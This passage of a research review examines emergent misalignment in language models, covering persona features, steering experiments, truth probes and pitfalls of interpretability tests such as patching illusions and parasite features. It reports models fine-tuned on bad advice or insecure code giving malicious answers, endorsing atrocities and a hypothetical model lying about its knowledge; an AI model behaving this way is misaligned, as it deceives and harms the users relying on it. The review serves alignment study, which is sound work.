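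The health result is more informative. If training on insecure code had produced many unrelated bad habits, it would be odd for health advice to correct them all so quickly. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. It seems that a model's broad character can change while the narrow habit of writing insecure code persists, and that health advice mostly affects the character. On a wider set of tests, some misbehavior had still not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

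### The loss of a good persona

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied Wang and colleagues' method to the features whose activation had decreased, instead of those whose activation had increased. The researchers steered the misaligned models with each of the 1,000 features that had decreased most, to see whether restoring a feature would restore alignment.

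Many of the most effective features concerned answering questions or giving advice. The one whose activation had fallen furthest was also the most effective. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with under 1% of answers incoherent. In chats, this feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and in web text, on instructional explanations in a tone like ChatGPT's usual one. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

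This could mean that fine-tuning removes a good character rather than adding a bad one. Researchers tested this by subtracting the assistant features from the original, well-behaved model, which should become malicious if losing these features is enough to cause misalignment. But many of the features that best restored alignment did little to produce misalignment. When researchers subtracted the assistant persona feature, another model described the answers as creative, abstract and whimsical.

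The finding therefore supports a different but compatible claim: the villain features seem to drive the malice, and the Assistant features seem to protect against it. But reducing the malice by restoring the Assistant features doesn't prove that their loss was a cause. Steering the model strongly toward the Assistant might suppress the villain persona even if the Assistant features had never weakened.

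The persona selection model predicts both changes. Its probabilities for the different characters add up to 1, so a villain can become more likely only if other characters become less likely. SAE features aren't probabilities, though, so one can rise without another falling. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model to be a harmless pirate. If the assistant persona feature fell as far as it does in the misaligned models and the pirate stayed harmless, that drop would not be enough on its own to cause malice.

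*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) defends a stronger version of the loss claim, that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training and lets the base model's behavior return. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one fine-tuned on insecure code. In one test, all three models processed an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base model and the insecure-code model gave the answer similarly high probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model's probabilities fell as the answer became more unethical.

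The similarity is real, but it doesn't mean the base model is a villain. A base model gives some probability to the words of all sorts of characters, so it should give a villain's line a higher probability than a polite assistant does. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the result counts against simple erosion. This version was already somewhat misaligned, scoring 7%, but after fine-tuning on bad advice it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree as the ordinary version, even though it had no safety training to lose. It did have a helpful persona to lose, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's version of the loss claim.

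### Replication in open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat these measurements on it. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen describe a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and looked at the 200 features that had shifted most. These included features for fictional villains, manipulation, cruelty and sarcasm. Setting ten of these to zero in each model made misaligned answers significantly less common, but didn't eliminate them.

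In Llama, the ten features also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less. Part of the rise might therefore come from fine-tuning on medical questions, regardless of whether the advice is good.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice in the same subject, then subtracted the second copy's activations from the first's. Any rise caused by the subject alone should cancel out. They did this for four models and three subjects, and features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play still rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

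They then tested 126 candidate features by steering, and about a fifth of them made an aligned model misaligned. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. In Qwen, the strongest feature reached only 16%.

They also steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. This is a demanding control because these features had risen too.

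| Model | Average misalignment, selected features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because most selected features produced little misalignment, but random ones produced almost none. So a feature's effect depends on what it represents, not only on whether its activation rose. The features whose activation rose most were no better at producing misalignment than those whose activation rose less. Most of the top 200 had no obvious connection to alignment and represented things like the structure of a conversation. The persona features therefore explain the harmful behavior much better than they explain everything that fine-tuning changed.

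The loss of the good persona also replicated. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, restoring a single feature for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, restoring a feature for polite uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3%.

### Taking the persona out before training

Model diffing starts from a model that already misbehaves, so researchers can choose features that fit the behavior they have seen. Nadaf instead extracted the persona first. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answer under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and kept the few directions that captured most of the difference, which together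 form a subspace.

Nadaf fixed the subspace before the tests, then removed it from the model's activations at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. If fine-tuning works by amplifying this persona, removing the subspace should prevent broad misalignment. Nadaf also added the subspace to a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
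| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | Up to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random vector added | 0% |

These are the clearest results in favor of the claim, since they could easily have contradicted it. But the model with the subspace removed also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character, or prevented the model from learning the narrow task at all. If so, it is less surprising that the training didn't generalize to other subjects.

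When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. Either the fine-tuned model also produces the behavior in other ways, or the later intervention was weaker. The subspace also came from an instruction-tuned model, so this experiment can't establish that pre-training created it. The SAE from GPT-4o's base model is better evidence on that point, but it comes from a different model.

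*Intrinsic Guardrails*, an ICML 2026 paper by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, reports almost the reverse. Removing the "evil" persona vector drove misalignment above 40%, and amplifying it cut misalignment below 3%. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that adding an evil vector makes a model talk about unethical acts. One possible explanation is that a direction separating good from evil text can help a model recognize evil as well as express it, and a model that can't recognize a harmful answer may have trouble avoiding it. The cheese vector raised a similar question, because changing what the mouse detects can look like changing its goal. Whatever the explanation, a label such as "evil" isn't enough to predict which way steering will push the behavior.

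### Tracing the features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues also asked what kind of text the models could have learned these characters from. The developers haven't released the models' pre-training data, so the researchers used a million web pages from an open collection instead. They ran the pages through the models. Then, for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation.

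The top pages included descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts full of mockery. The pages for the villain features concentrated on a few topics, while those for sarcasm covered many and shared only their tone. This fits the persona explanation, but a page can activate a feature without having created it. To show that the features come from such pages, researchers would have to pre-train a model without them.

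Vetter and colleagues ran a test that required fewer resources, fine-tuning models on the pages they had found. When they used the raw text of the top 1,000 pages for each feature, 21 of the 23 features rose, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Versions of the pages tidied into question-and-answer form did not make the models coherently misaligned either. The highest misalignment rate from the tidied versions was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

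This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that amplifying a villain feature causes misalignment. The models trained on raw pages often produced something like web text instead of answering, so there was little chance for a villain persona to replace the Assistant.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random pages, the misalignment rate was 4.0% under the same settings. So the content of the pages matters, and so does having a language model turn it into an assistant's replies. Nobody yet knows whether the second effect comes from the format or from the model's writing style.

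Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. This seems to describe the claim better than amplification alone. A novel about a murderer and an assistant that gives murderous advice may both activate a villain feature, but only the assistant's advice is evidence about who the Assistant is. This version of the claim predicts that human-written bad advice would cause misalignment if it were written as an assistant's answers and a model could learn it without becoming incoherent.

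Wang and colleagues found some evidence on this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, including insecure code and wrong math solutions. Misalignment was below 1% unless the model had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Most of the human errors were presumably innocent, though, unlike the synthetic bad advice, which was wrong on purpose. If the persona explanation is right, that difference should matter.

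### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If different training sets all bring out the same character, the resulting models should resemble one another internally. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' description of the experiment, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several other misaligned models made them more aligned. The directions extracted from different models were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

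Later work found similar convergence in other parts of the network. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how much each head pushed the activations toward misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

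Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. Misalignment fell from 39% to 23% in the medical version, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions are large.

Most of this evidence comes from models that might converge because their training data was similar. Nadaf's comparison between models, which also found strong convergence, used models trained on the same three subjects as Haseeb and Tahir's. All three training sets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers.

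Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with less similar training sets. One contained only odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as computer code with the same content. They then extracted a misalignment direction from each resulting model.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity of the directions |
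|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

Training on bad medical advice produced nearly the same direction as training on text expressing a love of bad music, but training on the same medical advice written as code produced a quite different one. If the direction represented only a malicious character, it should have depended more on the content of the training data and less on the format. Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, and the model became more misaligned.

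That last result is hard to reconcile with one direction for all misalignment, and easier to reconcile with a mixture of persona features. Training GPT-4o on insecure code produced a different mixture than training it on bad advice, even though the toxic persona feature rose in both cases. Two models could share that feature and still have very different overall directions if the other components are large enough. We don't yet know whether this is true of Olmo. Researchers could check by comparing how each kind of training changes its individual features, rather than comparing only the overall directions.

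### Whether a role-playing model believes its part

None of these experiments shows whether a misaligned model is only playing a villain while the network keeps its usual picture of the world, or whether that picture has changed too. Sturgeon and colleagues, who used truth probes on models that played historical figures, also applied them to emergently misaligned models in June 2026.

In the role-play half of the study, the researchers took 15 historical personas and wrote false statements that each would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light waves. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 questions with in-character answers for each persona.

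For the other half, they fine-tuned the same kind of model to produce emergent misalignment and tested it on false statements in 13 categories. Some denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them, and others were neutral. In both halves, they trained a probe on 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. They measured how far fine-tuning shifted the false statements on a scale from 0 (typical false statements) to 1 (typical true ones).

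They also tested behavior. They wrote a false statement into the model's reply, asked the model whether it was sure, and recorded how often it stood by the statement. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

| Fine-tuning | Shift toward true | Stands by the statement | Reasons from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
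| Historical persona, more thorough training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model that had learned to speak as Darwin usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. The misaligned model stood by its falsehoods more often than by ordinary truths (56% versus 35%), even though it gave openly misaligned answers to only 6% of ordinary questions.

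The figures 0.05 and 0.28 are hard to compare directly. The higher one covers only statements about historical atrocities, where the shift was largest, and scores for neutral statements hardly changed. The behavioral results for the misaligned model cover all 13 categories. The two figures also concern different subjects, and a model may not treat a mistaken theory of light the way it treats the denial of a massacre. A closer comparison would use a model explicitly trained to play a villain and score it on the same statements about atrocities.

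Sturgeon and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Misaligned models still shifted more than character-trained ones when both had the same amount of training, and insecure code produced the same kind of shift in another model. Fine-tuning might also have changed how the network encodes truth, which could make a probe trained before fine-tuning unreliable. The truth direction in the misaligned model had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original, compared with 0.97 for the historical personas. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. In the misaligned models, the old probe gave shifts at least as large as the new probes did. But the researchers acknowledge that the probes may measure how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

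The historical personas fit the mask explanation quite well. The model says what Darwin would have said, but its activations still represent his mistakes as false, and it stops asserting them under pressure. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because the model's representation of which statements are true shifted more than it should have if the model were only playing a villain.

One possible explanation for both results is that a model asked to be Darwin represents the Assistant playing Darwin without sharing his mistaken beliefs, whereas a model fine-tuned on bad advice gets evidence about the Assistant itself. This would fit the suggestion that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant's role. It would also explain why thorough character training, which aims to change the model's default persona, falls between the two on the probe.

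Sturgeon and colleagues propose the stronger hypothesis that emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues found suggests a way to test this. Researchers could restore a misaligned model's behavior by training it on a few correct answers about health, then measure its scores on the atrocity statements again. If the scores returned to normal, the shift probably belonged to the persona. If they stayed high while the model behaved well, fine-tuning would have changed something besides the persona, and restoring the Assistant persona would have hidden that change without reversing it.

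## Ruling out other internal explanations that fit the same result

Suppose researchers retrain a misaligned model to behave well and then run the truth probes again. Whatever the scores, whichever side they count against can reply that the probes measure plausibility rather than belief. If people can always blame the measurement, a claim about the model's internals becomes as hard to refute as the behavioral explanation it came from. A result that matches the prediction can also mislead if some other process inside the network would have produced it too.

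### Steering through a pathway the network doesn't use

Researchers can resample activations along a single direction instead of replacing whole channels. If *a* is the network's activations for the current input, *a*′ its activations for another input and *v* a direction of length 1, the new activations are

*a* + (*a*′ · *v* − *a* · *v*)*v*.

This is called subspace patching. If the output then changes to fit the other input, this suggests that the network stores the relevant information along *v*.

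Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong, using a network with only three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

The network therefore copies its input to its output entirely through unit 3. Unit 1 also holds the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always 0.

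An input of 1 produces (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second into the first along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two projections differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit 3. The patch produces this output by turning a difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, into activity in unit 2, which is normally inactive.

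Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their task, Mary and John go shopping, John gives something to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to look in two parts of the model for a direction that carries this signal. One was an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately and that the earlier research had found hardly matters for this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

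The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

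In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't normally affect the output, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. After the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so training can't have put the mechanism there.

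The illusion may also explain why earlier researchers could change a fact that a model recalls, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, by editing layers that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that such an edit can activate an unused pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test in the table's second row to unit 3 of the small network, the unit that actually determines the output. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects a direction that both sides agree is genuine.

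That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than 1. If we stretch it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output becomes 5 and unit 3 passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects its output. So the objection is right about the small network, where the test can't separate the two directions whether or not we stretch the vector. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the axes could make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model, which is harder to justify.

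Wu and colleagues also dispute the measure. The MLP patch changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. If a patch lowered the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure in the table would show an effect of about 50% even though no answer had changed. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a job, so a component that reliably shifts the odds by half matters. Both points are reasonable, and a published test should report both measures. But the random-weights result is hard to dismiss on either measure.

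### Random vectors and normal ranges

The usual control, a random change of the same size like the one in the maze experiments, would probably not have exposed the illusion. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and in a space that size a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given direction. A random change therefore has little effect on the pathway that a search has found. A stricter control repeats the whole search where it should fail, such as in a layer with random weights. For a persona vector, researchers could sort the answers into two groups at random, subtract one group's average from the other's, and scale the result to the original vector's length.

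Another check is to compare the edited activations with those that ordinary inputs produce. In the three-unit network, unit 2 is always 0 and the patch sets it to 2, so the edit fails this check. Researchers should also check combinations of values. Each value in the activations (3, 0, 1) is normal on its own, but units 1 and 3 always match, so no input could produce all three together. The constant offsets used on the key-collecting agent may also create activations that no ordinary input would produce.

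An edit outside the normal range can still be informative if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers, but the researchers have to show that it doesn't.

### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

A probe on unit 1 of the small network would read the input perfectly, although the output never depends on that unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect examples from real networks and brains in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much the information matters. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize it.

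The obvious check is to remove or change the information and see whether the behavior changes. This helps a lot, but it introduces other possible explanations for the result. For example, when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input.

An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. If researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song immediately gets worse, but if the region is permanently damaged, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. So a large effect from ablating a brain region or a network component doesn't establish what it normally does.

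One recommended test is to state the operation a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, if a direction in the model's activations is thought to represent lying, subtracting it should not change honest admissions of ignorance. Subtracting a direction that only made the model more talkative would probably change those admissions too.

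### Two algorithms that pass the same test

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. A mapping links each of the algorithm's variables, which are its intermediate results, to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the activations linked to it.

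To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers run the network on one input, called the base, and replace the activations for one of the algorithm's variables with those from another input, called the source. They make the same replacement in the algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

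A network with two hidden units should answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It answers "yes" when its score is above 0.5.

| Switches on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score (unit 1 − 2 × unit 2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One theorist says the network counts the switches that are on, holds the count in unit 1, and answers "yes" if the count is one. Another says the network uses a rule with an exception, in which unit 1 holds whether any switch is on, unit 2 holds whether both are, and the network answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is false.

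They test both accounts by replacing unit 1, but they happen to use only inputs with at most one switch on. There are three such inputs, which make nine pairs of base and source. Both accounts predict that the network will give the source's answer, and it always does, so each account has an IIA of 100%.

Next, they use a base with one switch on and a source with both on. Unit 1 becomes 2 and unit 2 stays at 0, so the score is 2 and the network answers "yes". The exception account predicts this answer, but the counting account predicts "no" because the count is two, not one. Across all 16 pairs of inputs, the exception account still has an IIA of 100%, while the counting account's falls to 69% (11 out of 16).

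The first theorist could reply that the two units hold the count together. Replacing both units always produces the source's answer, so the counting account again scores 100%. But replacing a whole layer would produce the source's answer in any network of this kind, so any algorithm in which one variable determines the answer would pass. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. The theorists should have specified which units hold which variables before the test.

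### How many explanations fit

A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of three units each on the two-switch task, then tried every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, some for each algorithm.

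The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, which matters little to someone asking whether the network is a planner. They also tested each circuit by removing everything else, which shows that the circuit could do the task but not that the full network relies on it. Perfect mappings for two different algorithms are still a problem for anyone who treats a perfect IIA as proof, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

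*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that larger language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, also contain circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

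One response is to make a claim that stays true whichever circuit is the right one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims a finite experiment can establish. Let *D* be the average evidence that each trial provides against the closest rival mechanism that would make the claim false. If *D* is 0, no number of trials will help. Otherwise, a test that wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept the true one eventually, needs on average at least

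ln(1/α) / *D*

trials. With α = 5% and *D* = 0.1, that is about 30.

They illustrate the first case with two small networks, one with feedback between its units and the other a simple chain. At the delay they studied, the two networks have identical outputs for every input, so *D* is 0 for any test that only compares inputs with outputs at that delay. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

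They then tested claims about how many attention heads are enough to carry some piece of information. For example, the claim that some set of at most three heads is enough can be true even if several different sets would do. In seven language models, the largest with 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and for 89%, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered beforehand. This is good evidence that researchers can settle narrow claims about real models. To settle a claim that a model has one goal, they would first need to state it just as exactly.

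### Mappings that fit anything

The theorist who moved the count from one unit to two made the mapping more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every answer, each layer has some setting that produces it.

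The idea behind the proof is that if every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs and then sets the activations to whatever will produce the algorithm's answer. The match then reflects the mapping and provides almost no evidence about how the network normally works.

Their proof covers only networks that can do the task, but in experiments using the task with Mary and John, they also reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

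One remedy is to restrict the mapping, usually to rotations or other linear functions. When Sutter and colleagues did this, IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But some networks store information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

The other remedy is to test on new inputs. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. Wu and colleagues call for a similar test in Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall, where each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts.

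Both remedies help, but a false claim can still pass with both in place. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent language model follows this rule. Yet with a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could change the verb by swapping the subject's gender, even on sentences held back for testing. The mapping had joined a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

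They call such a combination a parasite feature. It resembles the patching illusion, but both directions can be active in normal use. The edited activations may therefore resemble those that other inputs produce, so checking whether they fall within normal ranges could miss the problem.

A more plausible claim had the same fault. Llama-3.1-8B is good at adding two-digit numbers, and results on a benchmark had suggested that it might represent whether to carry a one. The slightly more flexible mapping seemed to find this variable. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the mapping had identified, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after they removed two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly seems to need the variable. This isn't quite conclusive, because accuracy was slightly lower than after the random removals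 and other components may have compensated.

The geometry was another reason for doubt. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the direction that changes the output, but the two were perpendicular for the carry and the absurd rule. The absurd rule is also a useful control, because a method's confirmation of a plausible claim is much weaker evidence if the method can also confirm a claim that everyone knows is false.

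### When a test finds nothing

When a test fails to find what a claim predicts, supporters can blame the tool without contradicting themselves. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody tests a claim in isolation. A prediction follows from a claim *H* together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, such as that the probe works and that the researchers chose the right layer. If the prediction fails, *H* or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which.

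Sometimes a null result is the tool's fault. Wu and colleagues looked for the signal about name order in single attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, and every head had an IIA of 0%. The combined output of the heads in that layer reached about 48%. The null result therefore counted against the assumption that a single head carries the signal, but not against the claim that the layer carries it.

If a search for a variable fails, the claim that the tool was at fault needs its own test. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, and a supporter could have said that rotations were too restrictive. A more flexible mapping later seemed to find the variable, but it had picked up a parasite feature instead.

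Researchers can prepare for this by listing their assumptions in advance and trying the tool on cases where they know the answer. Take the model that denies knowing about the 2024 Olympics, which might be playing a lying Alice or switching to an ignorant Bob. Suppose researchers train 20 models to lie and 20 to switch characters, and the lying direction is active in 18 of the liars and one of the switchers. They then test the model whose workings they don't know, starting from even odds, and the direction is inactive. The chance that the model is lying falls from 50% to

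(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

If the direction had been active in only four of the 20 liars, the same null result would leave the chance at 46%. These invented numbers illustrate why a null result means little until someone has measured how often the tool misses.

After the better validation, a supporter of the lying account can still argue that this model's lies differ from the planted ones. Lies that researchers deliberately train into a model may indeed be easier to detect than ones that arise by themselves. But the supporter now has to say what the difference is, and researchers can plant lies of that kind and try again. He et al. similarly checked their method on small networks with exactly known answers before applying it to language models.

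### A checklist for published tests

1. Did the researchers say which activations they would examine, and which result would refute the claim, before they looked?
2. Which rival explanation predicts the same result, and did they try an intervention on which the two differ?
3. Could ordinary inputs have produced the edited activations, including the combination of values?
4. Did random changes of the same size fail, and did the whole search fail on random weights or an absurd claim?
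5. If a probe found some information, did changing that information change the behavior?
6. How flexible was the mapping, and did it work on inputs unlike those used to fit it?
7. Did removing the structure do any harm, and if not, could other components have compensated?
8. If the test found nothing, how often had the tool succeeded on known cases of similar difficulty?
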